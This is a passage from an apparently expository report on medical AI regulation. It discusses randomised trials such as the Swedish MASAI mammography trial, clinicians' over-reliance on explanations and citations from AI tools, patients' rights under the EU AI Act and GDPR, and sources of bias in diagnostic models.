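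Searches of this kind can miss many studies. Lunde and colleagues acknowledge that companies may hold unpublished studies, that some FDA summaries were not available in full, and that the review did not look for unregistered studies. Trials that begin after authorisation, or that universities run without the maker, are also unlikely to appear in an FDA summary. The paper's table of the 34 trials lists none run in a single country outside the United States. Yet the GI Genius trial took place only in Italy, and the large mammography trial, whose software the FDA has cleared, took place only in Sweden. The review therefore either missed both trials or misclassified them.

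The method used by Lunde and colleagues therefore doesn't fully support their paper's title, which gives three as the number "actually tested on patient outcomes". But the conclusion would hold even if their search had found only one in ten of the patient-centred trials, because the true share would still be about 2%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review that started from the medical literature instead of FDA records, supports the same conclusion. It covers 21 studies, of which one was a randomised trial and none measured patient outcomes.

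### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which is missing from Lunde and colleagues' table, is among the largest randomised tests of a diagnostic AI tool. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, and there are too few radiologists. The investigators tested whether software could safely take over part of that work.

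Between April 2021 and December 2022, investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

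The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grow quickly between screenings, and others were already present at screening but the radiologist missed them. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If the software wrongly reassured radiologists, the rate of interval cancers would rise.

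The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The investigators decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
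| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Radiologists also did 44% less reading in the AI-supported group. A health service short of radiologists can therefore use one reader plus the software instead of two readers for most women, without a large increase in missed cancers.

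It is still uncertain whether AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer with AI, or 82 cases against 93. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial succeeded because the upper end was below its limit of a 20% rise, but it would have failed with a 15% limit. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues report those differences only descriptively.

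The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Nobody knows the true number of cancers in a screening trial, so investigators divide the number found at screening by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. Sensitivity therefore rises whenever radiologists find more cancers at screening, including any that would never have made the woman ill. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis and leads to treatment without benefit.

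For every 100,000 women, the AI-supported group had about 140 more cancers found at screening and 21 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra 140 must therefore be cancers that would have surfaced after the two years, perhaps at the next screening, or never. The European panel thinks overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the increase because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to catch such cancers, but a single round can't show how many of them would have become dangerous.

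MASAI did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer. It also took place in a programme where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the United States one radiologist usually does, so an American hospital that added the software would be making a different change and could not expect to halve its reading work.

### Should the FDA require trials?

The case for mandatory trials has four premises:

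1. A diagnostic device should improve patients' health.
2. Accuracy does not guarantee that it will.
3. Randomisation is the only reliable way to separate the tool's effect from other differences between patients or hospitals.
4. Makers will rarely run such trials unless they have to.

Few people dispute the first, and the FDA's regulation weighs probable benefit to health. TRICORDER supports the second. The third is a little too strong, since a very large effect can be obvious without randomisation. But most diagnostic tools have modest effects, which are easy to confuse with differences between the patients who get the tools and those who don't.

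The two counts support the fourth premise. Lunde and colleagues suggest this is because investors in start-ups reward FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers pay for cleared devices without asking for outcome data. Among the exceptions, the makers of GI Genius and CADDIE did seek randomised evidence, in a field where the FDA's guidance suggests an outcome study may be appropriate. Charities and public bodies paid for the TRICORDER and MASAI trials.

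Some supporters of stricter evidence would also cite safety. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank after adjustment for other features of the devices. For a typical device that combines software with hardware, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was several times larger than the gap. Few of the studies were randomised, so even a clear result would have supported clinical studies in general rather than randomised trials in particular.

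Lunde and colleagues propose that device makers gather evidence in stages. Makers would first test a device on varied stored data, then run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance. Afterwards they would run a trial of at least 2,000 patients with patient-centred outcomes. Congress would probably have to change the law first, because the FDA can't demand more evidence than it needs to judge equivalence.

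The usual objection to randomised trials is their cost and delay. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, but it was too small to show whether interval cancers fell. If the true rates are those it observed, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A trial of 2,000 women, the minimum in the staged proposal, would produce three or four interval cancers. A single minimum for every device makes little sense when some diseases are hundreds of times rarer than others.

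People who make this objection can accept all four premises and still think the burden of a trial is too great, particularly for software that only measures an organ or reorders a worklist. But trials can be faster than MASAI. TRICORDER randomised whole practices instead of individual patients, took diagnoses from existing health records and had results after 12 months of use.

Another objection is that software changes during the trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the maker has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the two on stored mammograms from Norway. The new version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the old one. For interval cancers there was no real difference (44.5% and 45.0%).

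Even if this objection is right, the trial's result still holds for the version it tested. An accuracy study like the Norwegian one is a reasonable way to check whether it also holds for a new version. If the new version does at least as well on the same images, and radiologists use it in the same way, there is little reason to expect worse results in patients. Much of what a trial measures, such as whether doctors open the software at all, doesn't depend on the version. A change in how clinics use the tool, such as letting it clear mammograms without a radiologist, would need a new trial.

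A third reply is that some links between early detection and outcome are already established. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* notes that randomised trials have confirmed that finding breast cancer early through mammography reduces deaths. A tool that finds the same cancers at the same stage should bring the same benefit, so measuring deaths again would waste years. The FDA reasoned similarly about ContaCT, and its guidance reserves outcome studies partly for cases where the benefit of accurate diagnosis is unclear.

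This is the best of the replies, but it works only where the trials already exist. It also assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones, which is doubtful if the software finds milder disease than doctors did. And it covers only the last step, from diagnosis to health. Heart failure is treatable, and earlier treatment is presumably better, but that did not help patients in TRICORDER practices whose doctors did not use the device. A short trial that measures diagnoses or treatment, without waiting for deaths, would fill that gap for tools whose benefit depends on busy people using them.

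Supporters of the remaining proposal accept that outcome evidence is necessary, but would authorise tools on accuracy and run the trials afterwards. Patients would get useful tools sooner, and researchers could study them in ordinary clinics. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this kind of research in Germany. According to the European panel, non-randomised studies of AI-supported mammography have found increases in detection of 17% and 18%. The randomised MASAI trial found an increase of 29%, so for this use the weaker designs at least found an effect in the same direction.

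A company already selling a product has little to gain from a trial that might show the product doesn't help. Randomisation also gets harder as hospitals adopt the tool, because doctors who rely on it may not agree to work without it. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI for mammography, according to Lund University. A control group there will soon be hard to find. Trials after authorisation would therefore need a fixed deadline, with the maker at risk of losing its authorisation if it missed the deadline or the trial failed.

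## What explanation can and cannot do

A trial can show that a tool helps patients on average, but a doctor looking at one result wants to know whether that result is right. Many people hope that an explanation will make this clear. Congress acted on this hope when it exempted decision-support software from FDA review on condition that clinicians can check the basis of its advice. Since 2023, several groups have tested whether clinicians catch more mistakes when a tool's results come with explanations.

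### Four kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least four things, and each suits a different audience.

A **readable model** is a model whose entire calculation a person can follow. A score that adds one point for high blood pressure and two for an earlier stroke is readable because a doctor can redo the sum by hand. Reviewers gain most from such models because they can check every rule before the product goes on sale. The stroke tool ContaCT is partly readable. Anyone can follow its final step, which compares a length with a threshold, but not the image analysis before it.

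An **after-the-fact account** gives reasons for one output of a model whose workings nobody can read directly. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A feature list ranks the patient's data, such as age or blood pressure, by how far each item pushed the result up or down. Some tools show similar cases from the training data, and a language model can generate a written explanation of its output. These accounts are mainly for clinicians, who have to accept or reject the output. The account usually comes from a separate calculation, so it may not match what the model did.

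**Transparency** means disclosing facts about the tool as a whole: what it is for, what data the maker built and tested it on, how well it works and where it fails. FDA reviewers need these facts in the most detail. Hospitals need them when they choose a product, and clinicians need a shorter version when they use it.

Few patients could make much use of a heat map, so information for the patient covers whether software took part in the diagnosis, what it found, how often it is wrong and what the other options are.

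### What the FDA asks for

In June 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published a set of principles titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. It defines transparency as the degree to which "appropriate information" about a device is clear to the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". Logic means how the device reached an output, and explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic.

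The phrase "when available" leaves room for devices whose logic nobody can explain. The regulators call it valuable to provide the logic if users can easily understand it, but most of their advice concerns other facts:

- the device's medical purpose, its intended users and the patients it suits;
- how it fits into clinical work, and whether it informs or replaces a professional's judgement;
- its performance, benefits and risks, and the confidence intervals for its outputs;
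- known biases, ways it can fail, and groups of patients who were scarce in the data;
- how the maker monitors and updates it.

The audience includes patients, carers, hospital administrators and insurers as well as clinicians. The regulators also care about when people get the information. A hospital needs detailed information when it decides whether to buy a device, while a doctor may need an on-screen warning at a risky step or when a feature of the scan makes the result less reliable. The document presents all this as "considerations", so makers are not required to follow it.

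The FDA's 2025 draft guidance applies some of these ideas to labelling, the instructions and other information that come with a device. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices* summarises the advice as clear, user-friendly labelling that covers what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it. The agency also suggests a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits in a fixed layout. According to DLA Piper (2025), the appendices recommend formats for the card. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* notes that they include a sample card and a sample public 510(k) summary containing one. If makers followed that sample, anyone could compare two products using their public summaries.

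None of these documents requires an algorithm that people can understand. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that regulators rely mainly on performance tests and development records, without knowing how a model reaches its decisions. It adds that the European Union's device regulation does not require explainable models either. The FDA's binding rules, such as the special controls for triage software, also require transparency rather than explanation.

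### How much makers disclose

The public record falls well short of the FDA's advice. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than one in five public summaries fully reported sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported patients' race or ethnicity. The first figure overstates the gap somewhat, because sensitivity means little for software that only outlines an organ or sharpens an image.

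A summary may also leave out material that reviewers saw. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* acknowledges this limit in its audit, though its authors expect most safety and efficacy data to appear in the summaries. So these counts measure what the public can find and don't show that the FDA cleared devices without seeing the evidence.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a European audit, used a questionnaire to rate how much the makers of medical AI products disclose publicly. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Products with a peer-reviewed publication scored at least 22.7%, while those without one scored at most 11.8%, which suggests that scientific journals supply much of what outsiders know. The paper calls for the law to require such disclosure, since a company can choose whether to publish.

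A hospital that buys a device receives its labelling, which may contain more than the public summary. Patients, outside researchers and hospitals still comparing products may have only the public documents.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

The main argument for explaining individual results is that it lets clinicians catch a tool's errors. If a skin app classifies a mole as malignant and its heat map highlights a ruler at the edge of the photograph, the doctor can ignore the result. Supporters also expect explanations to help doctors judge how much to trust a tool, and to help patients contest decisions and give informed consent.

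Clinicians need help recognizing wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The setting was artificial and the suggestions had a high error rate, but the drop is so large that even weaker automation bias would matter in ordinary practice.

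*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations reduce this problem. It included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions. The predictions for three of those six came from a deliberately biased model. A randomly chosen 226 of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions, and the other 231 did not.

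Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful partial benefit, but it does rule out explanations making up for the whole loss. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with explanations while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. This is weak support for that argument, because accuracy fell further without explanations.

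The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The biased model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age, such as bone density. Its heat map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) attributes over-reliance on AI tools to mental shortcuts. People often agree with a tool because it gives an explanation, without analysing that explanation. Designs that make users think first, for instance by having them record their own answer before they see the tool's, reduce over-reliance but are less pleasant to use.

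Other experiments point the same way, although few of them tested the question directly. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Most of the studies used heat maps or similar methods. The table gives the results of those that measured an outcome explicitly:

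| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The two studies that found better resistance to wrong advice used designs meant to provoke doubt, one of which presented opposing arguments, as in a court case. Two other studies found harm. In one of them, clinicians followed 86% of the advice that the investigators had deliberately made wrong.

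The evidence that explanations improve diagnostic decisions looks stronger than it is, because some studies credit the explanation with gains that came from the AI's prediction. Ud Din and colleagues count an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans as a positive result. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map, so most of the gain came from the prediction. In the one study that used heat maps in live emergency care, 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses.

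The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten participants.

### What a heat map marks

A heat map can mislead in two ways. It may not reflect what the model used, or it may not cover the disease.

Researchers test the first possibility by replacing the model's learned settings with random numbers and drawing the map again. A model with random settings contains no information about disease, so its map should look quite different. If the map looks much the same, it mostly traces features of the image, such as edges, and reveals little about the model. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that many heat-map methods do not depend on the model they are supposed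 to explain.

Researchers test whether a heat map marks the right place by comparing the highlighted area with the abnormality's actual location. Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which heat maps located abnormalities less accurately than networks built to locate them. In a study of prostate MRI that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, radiologists found the maps difficult to interpret and rated every method poorly, and their trust fell because the maps marked the wrong places.

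A heat map can highlight the right part of an image without showing whether the diagnosis is correct. The same patch of lung might be highlighted for pneumonia, a tumour or an old scar, and the doctor has to guess which of its features affected the result. A well-placed map can therefore make a wrong diagnosis look convincing.

Heat maps are easy to confuse with the marks that nodule-detection software places on a chest X-ray. The software's maker has to test those marks with radiologists. A heat map added to software that gives only a yes-or-no result may look just as precise without having been tested this way.

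### Written reasons and citations

Language models can give reasons in words, which doctors find easier to judge than patches of colour. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The study randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, some of it wrong.

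| Advice | Accuracy compared with no advice, in percentage points (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first diagnosis listed.

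Step-by-step reasons also beat the diagnosis alone, by 7.2 points, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors identify and correct a model's errors. The last column does not support that conclusion, since radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with or without the reasons. Some of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. An advantage remained after the investigators adjusted for this, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or wrong. The reasons may have worked mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, which is valuable but different from helping them catch errors.

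When GPT-4's advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the ranked list. This is awkward for the FDA, whose policy on decision-support software favours lists. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made only a few mistakes, and they fell on different cases in each format. Still, listing alternatives did not stop radiologists from choosing the one at the top.

An AI tool can also give citations as reasons for its answer, and a doctor can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to them. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

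Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they changed their minds depended on what they thought of the citations:

- When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the correct answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they did not.
- When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 92% of cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 35% if they thought they saw one.

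The last pair of figures rests on 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the citations themselves, so someone already persuaded by a wrong answer may have read its sources generously, although the instructions asked for separate judgements. Even so, the experiment shows why a simple rule of caution can't easily replace citations. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought a citation supported the answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. Trusting answers whose citations seemed to support them was therefore sensible in general, but it failed when those answers were wrong.

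Explanations may lead people to rely too much on AI advice, especially if they have no medical training. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. In them, explanations increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

### Trust that matches reliability

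Higher trust in an AI tool's advice helps patients only when the advice is correct, yet makers sometimes present higher trust as proof that an explanation works. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* calls accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice "appropriate reliance", and a doctor can fail at either.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* shows that clinicians' trust in an AI does not always match its reliability. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% on average. The software also displayed a certainty level for each diagnosis, which should have helped clinicians judge when to be wary, but their average trust score was 6.95 for high-certainty diagnoses and 6.96 for low-certainty ones.

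Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation, which showed images from the training data that resembled parts of the scan. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the prediction, and 14.3 with both. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but with ten participants the study could have detected only a large effect.

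Individual results varied widely around the average. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and prior opinions of AI didn't predict who would improve. A hospital therefore couldn't decide in advance which staff should see explanations. Participants became slightly more confident in their estimates, but their willingness to use such software in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

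The form of an explanation can also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a radiography experiment by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate when the tool pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. The radiologists were mostly unaware that the format had influenced them.

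Some evidence is encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies, out of 57, in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one, explanations helped clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or similar problems, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

### Test the tool, or build one that people can read

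Results like these support Ghassemi and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain a single decision to a doctor. They called thorough testing, on the developer's data and on data from elsewhere, "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". Babic and colleagues warned in the same year that an after-the-fact explanation can give users a false sense of understanding, and urged regulators to concentrate on whether a device is safe and effective in the hands of its users. The FDA already takes this approach with medicines, approving drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that they work.

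The usual reply is that testing measures how often a tool is right overall, but a doctor needs to know whether it is right about one patient. If the software relied on a mistyped laboratory value, a list of the features it used may reveal the error, while an earlier validation study cannot. Explanations may also help before a product goes on sale. If heat maps highlight rulers on many images, a developer knows what to fix. Nicolson and colleagues accept this use in development, but they also cite work in which explanations failed to expose false patterns of this kind, so developers can't rely on explanations alone.

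Most of the evidence against explanations concerns heat maps, and Ud Din and colleagues find somewhat better results for methods that show examples or use medical concepts. This partly answers the case against explanations, although few products have tested these other methods. If a maker claims that an explanation prevents errors, the FDA could ask it to support that claim, like any other, with a reader study that includes wrong outputs and compares readers with and without the explanation.

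In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build models people can read for high-stakes decisions, rather than explain opaque models after the fact. She reasoned that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, particularly for data made up of meaningful items such as age, diagnoses and laboratory values.

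Rudin's argument for readable models is strongest for risk scores. A score calculated from a dozen entries in a medical record rarely needs a neural network, and doctors could check a readable version line by line. The argument is weaker for images, because the raw data are millions of pixels and no short list of rules about pixels will find a tumour. Developers can still make parts of an image model readable, as Viz.ai did with ContaCT's length measurement. They can also build networks that classify an image by its likeness to stored examples, an approach Rudin helped to develop. Nicolson and colleagues tested a network of this type and found that its explanations did not significantly improve users' accuracy.

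In many of the remaining cases, the more accurate tool is the better choice. If a readable tool found 80 of 100 diseased patients and an opaque one found 87, with equal false alarms, choosing the readable tool would leave seven more people undiagnosed. When the two are equally accurate, the readable one is better because reviewers and doctors can find faults in it that the test sets didn't reveal.

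### What patients can demand

Consent and the right to contest a decision depend less on how well clinicians use explanations. A patient deciding whether to let IDx-DR examine their eyes needs to know how often it misses diabetic retinopathy, that it doesn't check for other diseases, and that an eye specialist could examine them instead. Giving patients this information is a form of transparency, and a readable algorithm would add little to it.

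Explanations can help patients contest some decisions. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion or another test without knowing the software's reasons. But a patient whose doctor refuses pain treatment because of a high opioid risk score has no test, such as a biopsy, that could settle the question. That patient needs to know which records raised the score, because one of them may be wrong or belong to someone else. The patient is better placed than the doctor to check the records that an explanation lists.

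The FDA's transparency principles include patients in their audience but give them no rights. European law does create rights, although the newest right does not cover most medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask the organisation that used an AI system in a decision about them, such as a hospital, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and credit, so it does not cover medical AI in general.

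Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk for another reason. Article 6 of the Act gives that status to products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, including the medical device regulation, and that need an independent assessment before sale. Software that reads mammograms is therefore high-risk but outside Article 86. Annex III does cover some health uses, including emergency patient triage, public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare services, and health insurance pricing. An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under both annexes, and patients could then use Article 86.

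For other devices, the Act helps the clinician more than the patient. Article 13 requires the maker of any high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and use its output properly.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies whether or not a product is a medical device. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people generally have the right to give their view, contest the outcome and have a human step in. Such decisions can use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

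Article 22 doesn't mention explanation, but Article 15 gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check, that this means an intelligible account of how the company used the person's own data to reach the result, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

Article 22 normally doesn't apply when a radiologist reads the scan and makes the diagnosis, because the decision is a human's. It is more likely to apply to an autonomous tool such as IDx-DR, since a family doctor may refer or reassure a patient on its result alone. In December 2023 the same court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Both rulings concerned credit, so it is uncertain how far they apply to medicine. If courts do apply them there, a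 doctor who approved every output without checking it would provide little of the human judgement that keeps a decision outside Article 22.

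## Bias review and privacy review

A patient who learns which records raised a risk score can dispute that result, but cannot tell from those records whether the tool makes more mistakes with women, Black patients or people scanned on an older machine. Bias here means a difference in accuracy between groups of patients. A tool that misses one case in eight in every group is inaccurate but not biased in this sense.

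The FDA considers bias when it judges whether a device is safe and effective for its intended patients. Privacy, meaning who may use a patient's data and for what purpose, falls mostly to other authorities.

### Where unequal accuracy comes from

The simplest cause of bias is too few training cases from some groups. A network trained on thousands of melanomas on pale skin and a handful on dark skin has had little chance to learn what melanoma looks like on dark skin. More data would help, but melanoma is rare in people with dark skin, so a maker may need years to collect enough. When the FDA authorised DermaSensor, it required the maker to keep testing the device once it was on sale, including in groups with few melanomas in the original studies.

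More data doesn't help if the labels are biased. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. Diagnostic tools can have the same problem. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in women and the labels come from their reports, the model learns to do the same. A test set with labels from the same source would count those misses as correct answers.

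Accuracy can also vary with the scanner. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers 20 products authorised in Japan, describes a lung-nodule program that found 65% of nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. False alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient, depending on the scanner's manufacturer. The patients scanned on each machine may have differed, which could explain part of the gap. But if accuracy does depend on the scanner, patients in poorer areas could get less accurate results if their hospitals have older machines.

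The last cause is the shortcut, such as the ruler in photographs of melanomas. A patient's race can also be a shortcut. In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, which radiologists cannot do. They could not explain how the networks did it, even after checking body mass and bone density. So deleting race from the data does not remove it from the images. If Black patients at the training hospital happened to have less pneumonia, a model could learn to lower its score for every Black patient. The study shows that a network can identify race, but not that any particular product uses it as a shortcut.

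### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested whether models miss disease more often in some groups. They trained networks on three public collections with 707,626 chest X-rays in total and counted how often a network labelled an X-ray "no finding" when the patient's report mentioned disease. If a tool used that label to sort patients, this error could send an ill person to the back of the queue.

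In the collection from a Boston hospital, the networks missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes. The miss rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. These were research models, so the result doesn't prove that any authorised device has the same fault.

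Bernhardt and colleagues replied in 2022 that the data were not enough to determine the cause. A program had extracted the labels from written reports, and it may have made more errors for some groups than for others. The groups also differed in how common each disease was, and the investigators had applied one threshold to everyone.

Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, as one would expect if the model gave those patients lower scores overall. If so, lowering the threshold for those groups would find more of their disease but also cause more false alarms. The software would need to know each patient's race or sex to apply the lower threshold, and many doctors and lawyers object to tools that treat patients differently by race.

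### Why equal accuracy is hard to prove

Suppose a maker reports that its tool found 9 of the 10 cancers among the Asian patients in its study. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The table gives the 95% intervals, calculated by the Wilson method, for the same observed sensitivity in larger groups:

| Cases found | Observed sensitivity | 95% interval |
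|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

A patient group in a study could realistically include only ten people with the disease. The study behind the retinal software AEYE-DS had 57 patients with the disease, so a group that made up a sixth of them would have had nine or ten.

Comparing two groups takes even more patients. If a tool's true sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in another, a study needs about 200 people with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If one person in ten has the disease, that means 2,000 people per group. If one of the groups makes up a tenth of the population, a random sample would have to include 20,000 people. Makers can reduce this number by seeking out patients who have the disease, as they do for the main test set.

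A statement that accuracy "did not differ significantly by race" means little without the number of cases. A small study will usually find no significant difference even when the tool is much worse for one group.

Testing many subgroups can make an unbiased tool look biased. If a tool is equally accurate for everyone and the maker runs ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gap. A single surprising subgroup result is therefore a reason to collect more data rather than proof of bias.

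### What the FDA recommends and what it can refuse

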